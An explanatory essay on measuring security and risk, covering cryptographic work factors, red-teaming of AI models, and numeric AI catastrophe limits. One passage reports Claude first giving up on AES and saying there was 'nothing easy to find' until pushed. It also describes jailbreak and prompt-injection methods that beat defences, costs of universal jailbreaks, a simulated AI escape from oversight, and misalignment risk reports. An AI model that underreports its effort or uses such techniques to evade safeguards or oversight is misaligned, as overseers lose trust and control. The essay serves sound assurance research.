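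This number remains meaningful under attack because the defender chooses the key at random and the attacker can neither influence nor observe the choice. An attacker who tries n keys therefore has an n/2¹²⁸ chance of finding the right one. The same machine would have to run for about 11,000 years to reach a one-in-a-billion chance, and ten times as many computers would still need more than 1,000 years. Few other security measures can support a figure as strict as aviation's 10⁻⁹ while someone is trying to make the system fail.

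Stating security as a work factor assumes that no faster attack exists, which cryptographers have not proved for the ciphers and signature schemes in use. A published attack proves that breaking a system takes at most a certain amount of work, but it doesn't establish the minimum. The work factor is therefore an upper limit on security, and new discoveries can only lower it.

A better attack can matter far more than faster computers. If an attack cuts the strength of a 128-bit key to 64 bits, the work falls by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The machine that needed 11 trillion years would then finish in 18 seconds. If computers doubled in speed every two years, hardware alone would take 128 years to have the same effect.

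### How HAWK lost its margin

In 2026 an AI system made a discovery of this kind about HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers wanted it to resist future quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use, and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. By the time of the discovery, HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the schemes chosen in May for the third round.

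*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

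HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes the grid in a way that hides its shortest steps, and anyone who finds those steps can forge signatures. The cost of finding them grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's grids that lets an attacker solve a problem with about half as many dimensions. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give these estimates for the two full-size versions:

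| Version | Dimension of the hardest step | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512, before | 452 | 2¹⁵⁰ |
| HAWK-512, after | 257 | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024, before | 940 | 2²⁸⁸ |
| HAWK-1024, after | 513 | 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic describes this as effectively halving the key strength. The exponents in the table fall by only 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024, partly because the attack that Straznickas and Weis proved correct may repeat its hardest step millions of times. Their less cautious estimate of the work required is about 2⁸¹ and 2¹⁴⁷, with exponents close to half the original ones.

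Even after the attack, the imaginary machine would need about 10 million years to break HAWK-512, based on the proven number of operations and counting one operation as one key. Straznickas and Weis also tested the attack on HAWK-256, a small version the designers had published as a challenge. The expected number of operations fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, and the attack recovered the secret keys within a few hours on one server. Anyone can check such a result by running the code. The designers could have restored the original strength by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. They withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), although Anthropic had told them about the attack in June.

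Experts had already identified where the weakness might be. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that anyone who knew an additional symmetry of the grid could halve the scheme's security bits. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers. At the time, nobody had published a symmetry that an attacker could use. Cryptography Engineering's blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack needed only a more thorough use of known tools, not fundamentally new mathematics.

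Two years of review was therefore weaker evidence than it sounded, because its strength depended on how many specialists had time to look. Such surprises can happen without AI. Anthropic notes that SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. But many more attackers could run a $100,000 search that needs no specialist in the field than one that needs a team of leading cryptographers.

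### How much does long study help?

AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, has received far more scrutiny than HAWK. The 128-bit version of AES encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much margin the full cipher has. Mythos improved the best attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. Cryptography Engineering calls this a modest improvement on work from 2013, because the attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ messages that the attacker chooses and the victim encrypts.

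LEA, a less prominent cipher, fared worse. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Neither result reaches the full cipher. The two examples fit the idea that a work factor deserves more trust when many people have tried to reduce it, but they do not establish a rule.

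A failed search for attacks is weak evidence of security if little effort went into it. Claude at first declined to pursue AES seriously and reported that there was "nothing easy to find". It found the new attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for original ideas. An assessor who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failed attack and treated it as stronger evidence of security than it was.

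Checking a claimed attack can also take longer than finding it. Claude found the improvement to the AES attack within a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Nobody can run an attack of 2⁸⁹ operations, so they had to check the reasoning.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards designed to resist quantum computers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. At the key sizes people use, the method is much slower than existing attacks, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness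 In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

The work factor of the two standards therefore stayed the same. But Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the family of problems the standards rely on, and a group of outside cryptographers expected others to improve the attack soon. Experts can expect the same work factor to last much longer for one scheme than for another, so a security claim should include those expectations as well as the work factor.

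In December, OpenAI and Anthropic made a more serious joint announcement: while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government, withheld their methods and moved their own systems' switch to the NIST standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

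The statement does not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot calculate new work factors. It says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". From the start, anyone who relied on the old figures had less protection than they thought, even if no attacker knew of the weaknesses. This differs from a pump that wears out, which was more reliable when new.

The US government made a similar assessment. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. However, the NSA called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a significant threat. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later.

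### Expiry dates

Describing an attacker makes a security claim testable. "This plant can stop an attack by two teams with explosives" and "no known method recovers this key in fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps" can both be proved wrong. But each claim reflects what attackers could do at the time, so it also needs a date after which it should not be relied on without a new assessment.

For encryption, that date depends on how long the information must stay secret. Suppose a hospital sends records that must remain private for 20 years, and it needs another four years to replace its encryption. An attacker can copy records the hospital sends in the fourth year and try to read them at any time in the following 20, so the current encryption must withstand every attack discovered in the next 24 years. Switching sooner shortens this period but does not protect records an attacker has already copied.

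Digital signatures usually give defenders more time. An attacker who learns to forge a signature gains little if everyone has stopped accepting the old keys. Nobody was using HAWK, so its failure did no damage. Had it been deployed, defenders could have replaced it before its full-size keys became practical to break.

Defenders can also prepare for a work factor to fall. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's November result recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. As with redundant safety channels, an attacker can break combined schemes one at a time, so two schemes that each take 2¹²⁸ steps to break take only 2¹²⁹ together. Combining them still helps if someone discovers a fast attack on one, because the other still takes 2¹²⁸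 steps.

Reactor operators can't replace their defences as quickly. If the NRC adds a second team of attackers to the design basis threat, a plant may need to build new barriers and train more guards, which takes time. Equipment with cryptography built into its hardware is also slow to replace. Its designers have to choose a margin large enough to cover attacks that people may discover before the equipment is retired, without knowing what those attacks will be.

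## What can attack testing establish about an AI system?

AI developers can describe the attackers a system should withstand, then pay people to act as those attackers. In this kind of testing, called red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail. Testers mostly look for prompt injections and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse.

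A successful attack proves that the system can fail, but a failed one shows only that the people who tried did not break it with the money, access and time they had. If ten testers each spend a week attacking a chatbot through its public website and find nothing, a single user who spends an evening on it will probably fail too. The result is much weaker evidence that the chatbot would withstand a group that can spend a year or has read the design of the safeguards.

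### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The easiest test to run replays a fixed list of known attacks and counts how many work. Developers can repeat it on every new version, but a defence can pass by blocking the listed attacks and little else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much such tests miss by adapting their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

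Two of the defences use extra instructions to keep an agent on the user's task. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that CaMeL's developers also used, as few as 1% of the fixed attacks succeeded against them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Filters that screen text for attacks did little better. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time.

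The results of attack testing also depend on what the attacker knows. One defence relies on a check whose details are meant to be secret. An automated search given no information about the check succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one given a full description.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. In a selected set of scenarios, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. A developer who tested only with the automated search would have missed weaknesses that people found.

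The study by Nasr and colleagues shows that these defences can be broken, but not how much effort that takes, because it assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. It also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. None of the 12 defences they tested limits an agent's actions by design, the way CaMeL does.

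Fixed tests can also mislead when developers compare models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its fixed jailbreak prompts were designed to break earlier models, so those models are bound to score worse. Half of these prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. OpenAI also ran adaptive attackers, which respond to the model's answers, and Astra did better than earlier models against those too.

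### How success grows with the number of attempts

The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 prompt injections from its public competitions. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This result does not show what the figure would be after 100 attempts. It would rise to about 45% if every scenario carried the same risk and the attempts were independent, but it would stay at 8.5% if 8.5% of scenarios always failed and the rest never did.

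Attacks that rarely succeed on any one attempt can still be likely to succeed over many attempts. In OpenAI's own prompt injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%, so attacks succeeded about 18 times less often against Astra. But at a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

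*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hughes and colleagues found that attack success follows a power law in the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues then derived how this can happen even when the chance of resisting each individual request falls exponentially with repeated attempts.

Suppose the chance p that one attempt succeeds varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a large set of harmful requests. The model resists n attempts at a given request with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The average over all the requests is

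∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

As attackers repeat their attempts, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls much more slowly than an exponential, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain. The same effect produced Anderson's K/t curve for software bugs. It also limits extrapolation, because the result after 10,000 attempts depends on requests that almost never succeed in the first 100, and testers have very little data on those.

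Attackers can also continue a conversation instead of starting a new one. Cisco compared single messages with longer exchanges on 15 models. In the longer exchanges, the attack success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4, but it fell for three versions of Amazon's Nova. Testers therefore cannot predict the results of one kind of test from the other.

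### How success changes with the attacker's capability

Panfilov and colleagues had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the safety training from 22 models so that they would carry out attacks. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

For a given target, the success rate s followed an S-shaped curve:

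ln[s/(1 − s)] = α + βδ.

Here δ is the capability gap, the attacker's score minus the target's, with both on the same logarithmic scale. Each target has its own fitted constants α and β. Attack success changes quickly with δ when the two scores are close and little when they are far apart. More capable attackers did better on average, and success dropped sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's.

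Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. The curve also implies that a model already in use becomes easier to break as attackers get access to better models.

The second prediction is more likely to hold than the first. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores suggested, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also reports contrary evidence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' capability with how well they resisted attacks by people in a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. A developer therefore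 can't assume that its next model will be more secure just because it is more capable.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Some harmful outputs are too rare to appear in ordinary tests but will still occur when a model answers billions of requests. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about three million clean results to show that an output occurs less than once in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict such outputs from much smaller samples.

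A model's answers are partly random, so it might refuse a request 999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful answer to each test request. They can often calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word, without waiting for the harmful answer to appear. They then study the riskiest requests. If one request in n has a chance of at least Q(n), their method assumes that, for large n,

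−ln Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵇ,

and fits b and c to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

For example, suppose that one request in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula shrinks it by another third for every further tenfold increase in n:

| Requests | Chance for the riskiest request |
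|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance, among 90,000 requests, of eliciting dangerous chemical or biological information. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error across all their settings was a factor of about 50. About 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake because it gives developers false confidence.

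The method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt. It can help a developer estimate what will happen when far more people use a model in familiar ways. It would not have predicted the jump from 1% to over 95% that Nasr and colleagues found, because their attackers switched to inputs that the fixed test did not contain.

Developers also need examples of rare failures so they can study and fix them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways to train a model to generate realistic examples on demand. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which collects genuine examples by repeated sampling and then trains the model on them. But if a failure occurs once in a million outputs, finding the first example takes a million samples on average.

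### Measuring effort in hours and dollars

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many harmful requests. By its December 2025 report, it had found one for every system it had tested. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, using a publicly known weakness. They needed more than seven hours and a new attack for another model released six months later.

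That fortyfold increase does not apply to every use of a model. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests.

The newest published figures are for cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's account, says AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

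These times depend heavily on the testers' access. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it access to prototypes, to versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. An outsider without this access might need much longer.

Counting expert hours also leaves out the work that computers do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how Davies's team used a program to send thousands of prompts to one model. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Tools like this could reduce the expert time needed for later attacks even if the models stay the same. Seven hours may also discourage a casual user but not someone who can pay a specialist for a day.

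In *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost in dollars. They randomly combined known components into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together 500 more. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
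|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure in FAR.AI's summary *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound, because the testers found no universal jailbreak for either model. All the cost figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

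If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of such attacks work. But the components can form more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 working attacks could remain. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. That omission may help explain why they found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol when AISI had found some for GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI's fixes could also explain the difference.

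Developers can reach more attackers through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. AISI notes that bounties can help companies find and block attacks that are spreading online. Unclaimed rewards are harder to interpret. If a $20,000 reward goes unclaimed for three months, perhaps nobody found an attack, but someone may have found one and decided it was worth more than the reward. The company may also not know how many people tried or for how long.

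Results from public competitions are hard to compare when organisers report only successes. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people produced 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another. These totals prove that both defences can fail, but without the number of attempts, they do not show which is harder to break.

### How to word a claim

A claim based on attack testing should describe what the testers did and limit itself to attackers like them. FAR.AI's results, for example, support this claim about GPT-5.6 Sol:

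In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 prewritten attacks, 500 of them from an experienced tester. None worked on 75% or more of the harmful requests in any of five areas.

FAR.AI could also state the 0.3% limit, at 95% confidence, for attacks assembled at random in the same way. Shortening this to "attacks succeed less than 0.3% of the time" would be wrong, because a real attacker can choose the components.

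A reader needs several details to judge whether such a claim covers the attackers they are worried about:

- **The attacker:** their skill, tools and access, and what they know about the defence.
- **The budget:** the number of attempts, the hours of expert work, and the money spent on computing.
- **The system:** the exact version and which safeguards were on. OpenAI tested Astra for jailbreaks without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so those results probably understate the protection users get. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI's attack, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.
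- **The definition of success:** what counts as a harmful answer. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were detailed and relevant, but not that they were accurate.

A claim based on attack testing needs a date, as a work factor does, and a plan for what happens after the test. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that a finite assessment cannot bound later behaviour if an attacker can wait until it ends, so a bound requires continued observation and the power to withdraw approval.

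Advances in attackers' tools can surprise even experienced testers. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would be able to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that the public versions have. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

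## Can AI developers be held to numeric risk limits like those for reactors?

Even a recent risk analysis has to be judged against a standard. Reactor regulators have numeric standards, such as the US objective of at most one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. Some AI researchers want a similar limit on the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe, and they want developers to be responsible for showing that their systems stay below it.

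### Russell's ceiling

The best-known proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Whitworth (2025) reports his reasoning in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. Russell starts from a limit of one in ten million per year for a nuclear meltdown. Because human extinction would be far worse, he puts the highest acceptable chance of it between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

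Russell wants governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Developers could release a system only after demonstrating that it has the necessary safety properties. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares this to the rules for aeroplanes and medicines.

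Russell's starting figure is stricter than the reactor limits described earlier, even the Dutch core-damage limit of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch instead reports Russell's meltdown figure as one in a million. If Russell had started from the US objective of 10⁻⁴ and tightened it by the same factor of 10 to 100, his ceiling for extinction would be 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ per year.

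His estimates of how far today's AI exceeds the limit vary too. He told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In February 2026 he said they were off by a factor of 10 to 50 million, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). The time period may explain much of the difference. If a 10% risk of extinction all falls in one year, it is 10 million times an annual ceiling of one in 100 million. Spread over a century, it is about 0.1% per year, or 100,000 times the ceiling.

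The exact limit hardly matters if company leaders' own estimates are even roughly right. Whitworth lists estimates of 10% from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 25% from Anthropic's, Dario Amodei. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. But these percentages are personal judgements, and they differ widely. Mint reports that Russell has heard 60% or 70% from engineers at AI companies, while Sarah Erfani, a professor on the same panel, did not expect "doom and gloom" within five years.

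By the 3/n rule, supporting an extinction-risk limit of 10⁻⁸ per year from experience would take 300 million years without an extinction. A developer would therefore have to calculate the risk, as reactor analysts do, but without anything like their failure records for pumps and valves.

### The Compton constant

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students want AI researchers to attempt such a calculation. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, define the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. The name refers to a story, which they call apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 after estimating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 × 10⁻⁵. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, citing *The Guardian*, gives his estimate as slightly under one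 in three million, about 90 times lower.

Engels and colleagues tested how well weaker language models can supervise stronger ones in four games, and used the results to predict how often supervision would succeed when the stronger model leads by 400 points on a chess-style rating scale. Even with a chain of intermediate models to help, they predict success in 51.7% of cases in a debating game and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The debating result is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. They do not propose a limit on risk.

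These are not yet estimates of the Compton constant. The games are simple, and the stronger models misbehaved because the researchers told them to. Tegmark himself puts the chance that advanced AI will pose an existential threat at 90%, according to dev.ua.

The paper also shows why a limit must specify how often people take the risk. Suppose humans could permanently lose control once in every period τ, with probability p each time. The time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

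t = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

If p is 1% and the risk recurs every month, this is less than six years. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ per month, it is about 1,900 years. The formula assumes that p never changes and that each period is independent. An AI that learned from failed attempts would break both assumptions, as would an adaptive attacker.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using risk limits less directly. A risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. A capability threshold is an ability that would require more safety measures if a model had it, such as giving instructions that help someone acquire a biological weapon. The paper recommends that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds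 because capabilities are easier to test.

Suppose a regulator decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by at most 0.01 percentage points. If analysts expect ten groups a year to try, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 100,000. The capability threshold is the level of help that experts think would exceed that limit. No experiment could measure such a small change, so experts must still use their judgement, but the number makes their reasoning explicit. The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft software has a similar role.

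Koessler and colleagues don't suggest a number for AI, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose one. Most regulators in other industries seem to have copied existing limits, but these vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 10⁻⁶ per year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 10⁻¹¹ for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. A regulator who, like Russell, wants to borrow a limit could therefore defend figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

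The limit must also have a defined scope. If it applies to the whole industry and developers release 50 advanced models a year, each model might get a fiftieth of the total, much as Concorde's regulators divided their limit among a hundred failure conditions.

Deciding what to compare a new model with is harder. A company could argue that its model adds almost no risk because a competitor already sells a similar one, and the competitor could say the same. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

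### A risk model from attacker to harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes how assessors could apply the reactor engineers' method to a general-purpose AI system. A reactor analyst starts from a list of known equipment and initiating events, but nobody has such a list for AI. The assessors therefore work through different aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, and sample the hazards each could create. They trace the causes of harm both forward from the system and backward from the harm. They record the reasoning behind each estimate in a workbook so that others can challenge it.

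Models of cyber misuse have gone further towards producing numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) begins with a set of attack scenarios and uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to estimate the harm in each without AI. Human experts and language models then estimate how an AI model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill, would change each part of the scenario. A Bayesian network, which represents how uncertain quantities affect one another, combines these estimates.

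The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a calculation works. Criminals use an AI model to break into companies and demand ransoms.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Main basis for the estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 75 | Expert judgement |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 40 | Expert judgement |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 10% | Expert judgement, informed by test scores |
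| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million | Records of past attacks |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $600 million | The four inputs multiplied together |

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. Without AI, an attacker might have a 40% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of then reaching the important files, and a 25% chance of then locking them before anyone intervenes, which gives a 5% chance overall. With AI, the experts might raise their estimates for these steps to 50%, 60% and one in three, which gives 10%.

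The only direct measurements of the AI are its test scores. Records of past attacks support much of the column for the case without AI, although victims don't report every attack. Estimating the number of successful crimes from a test score requires judgement.

Suppose the experts are 90% confident that each of the four inputs with AI lies between half and twice its estimate. If their errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, some will cancel out, and the 90% range for the total will run from a quarter of the estimate to four times it, or $150 million to $2.4 billion. But experts who overrate AI will probably overrate it in several inputs at once. If all four inputs are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the total could be as low as $38 million or as high as $9.6 billion.

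If the limit were $1 billion a year, the central estimate would fall within it, but the upper end of either range would exceed it. A regulator would therefore have to specify how much damage is acceptable and how confident a developer must be that damage will stay below that limit.

Another problem with the first two inputs is that attackers choose them and can change them when defences change. The third is more stable because it describes what happens once a particular attack begins, but even that estimate can quickly go out of date. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes how the threat changed in less than a year, from AI that assisted individual criminals to agents that carried out multi-stage attacks. It still recommends Bayesian networks as part of the solution, with benchmark and red-teaming results as inputs.

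### What the rules require in 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for training compute but no maximum probability of harm. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Koessler and colleagues note that the Act requires measures to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, and that a risk threshold could help to ensure this.

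The EU AI Act's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for risk tiers defined by what a model can do. Probability estimates are optional. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but the Act sets no numeric risk limit, so the Commission cannot penalise a company for exceeding one.

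Companies' own frameworks have also relied on capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published them, and that companies seemed to focus on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm without considering how likely that harm was.

In 2026 Anthropic replaced much of its framework with a more flexible one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company now publishes a risk report every three to six months and relies on making a strong argument that its models are safe. Mowshowitz calls this a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who criticises the company for abandoning its promise to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for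 flexibility.

People can disagree about when a company crossed a threshold, even one based on a measurable quantity. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how much AI accelerates AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in November, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

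### METR's review of a "low" risk

Anthropic grades its overall risks in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that its models would act against people's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the misalignment model as the most formal of the report's three main risk models, but the model's conclusion is still a word, which one reader might take to mean one in a hundred and another might take to mean one in a million.

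METR had already disagreed with one of these grades. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

In its October 2026 review of the misalignment grade, METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

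A hypothetical calculation shows why the reason for the low grade matters. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that tests would reveal such aims half the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls only to about 2.6%. Suppose also that a model with dangerous aims has just a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe because its capabilities are limited. The overall risk is then about one in 39,000. If the next model is capable enough to raise that one-in-1,000 chance to one in ten, the overall risk rises to about one in 390, even though the evidence about its aims has not changed.

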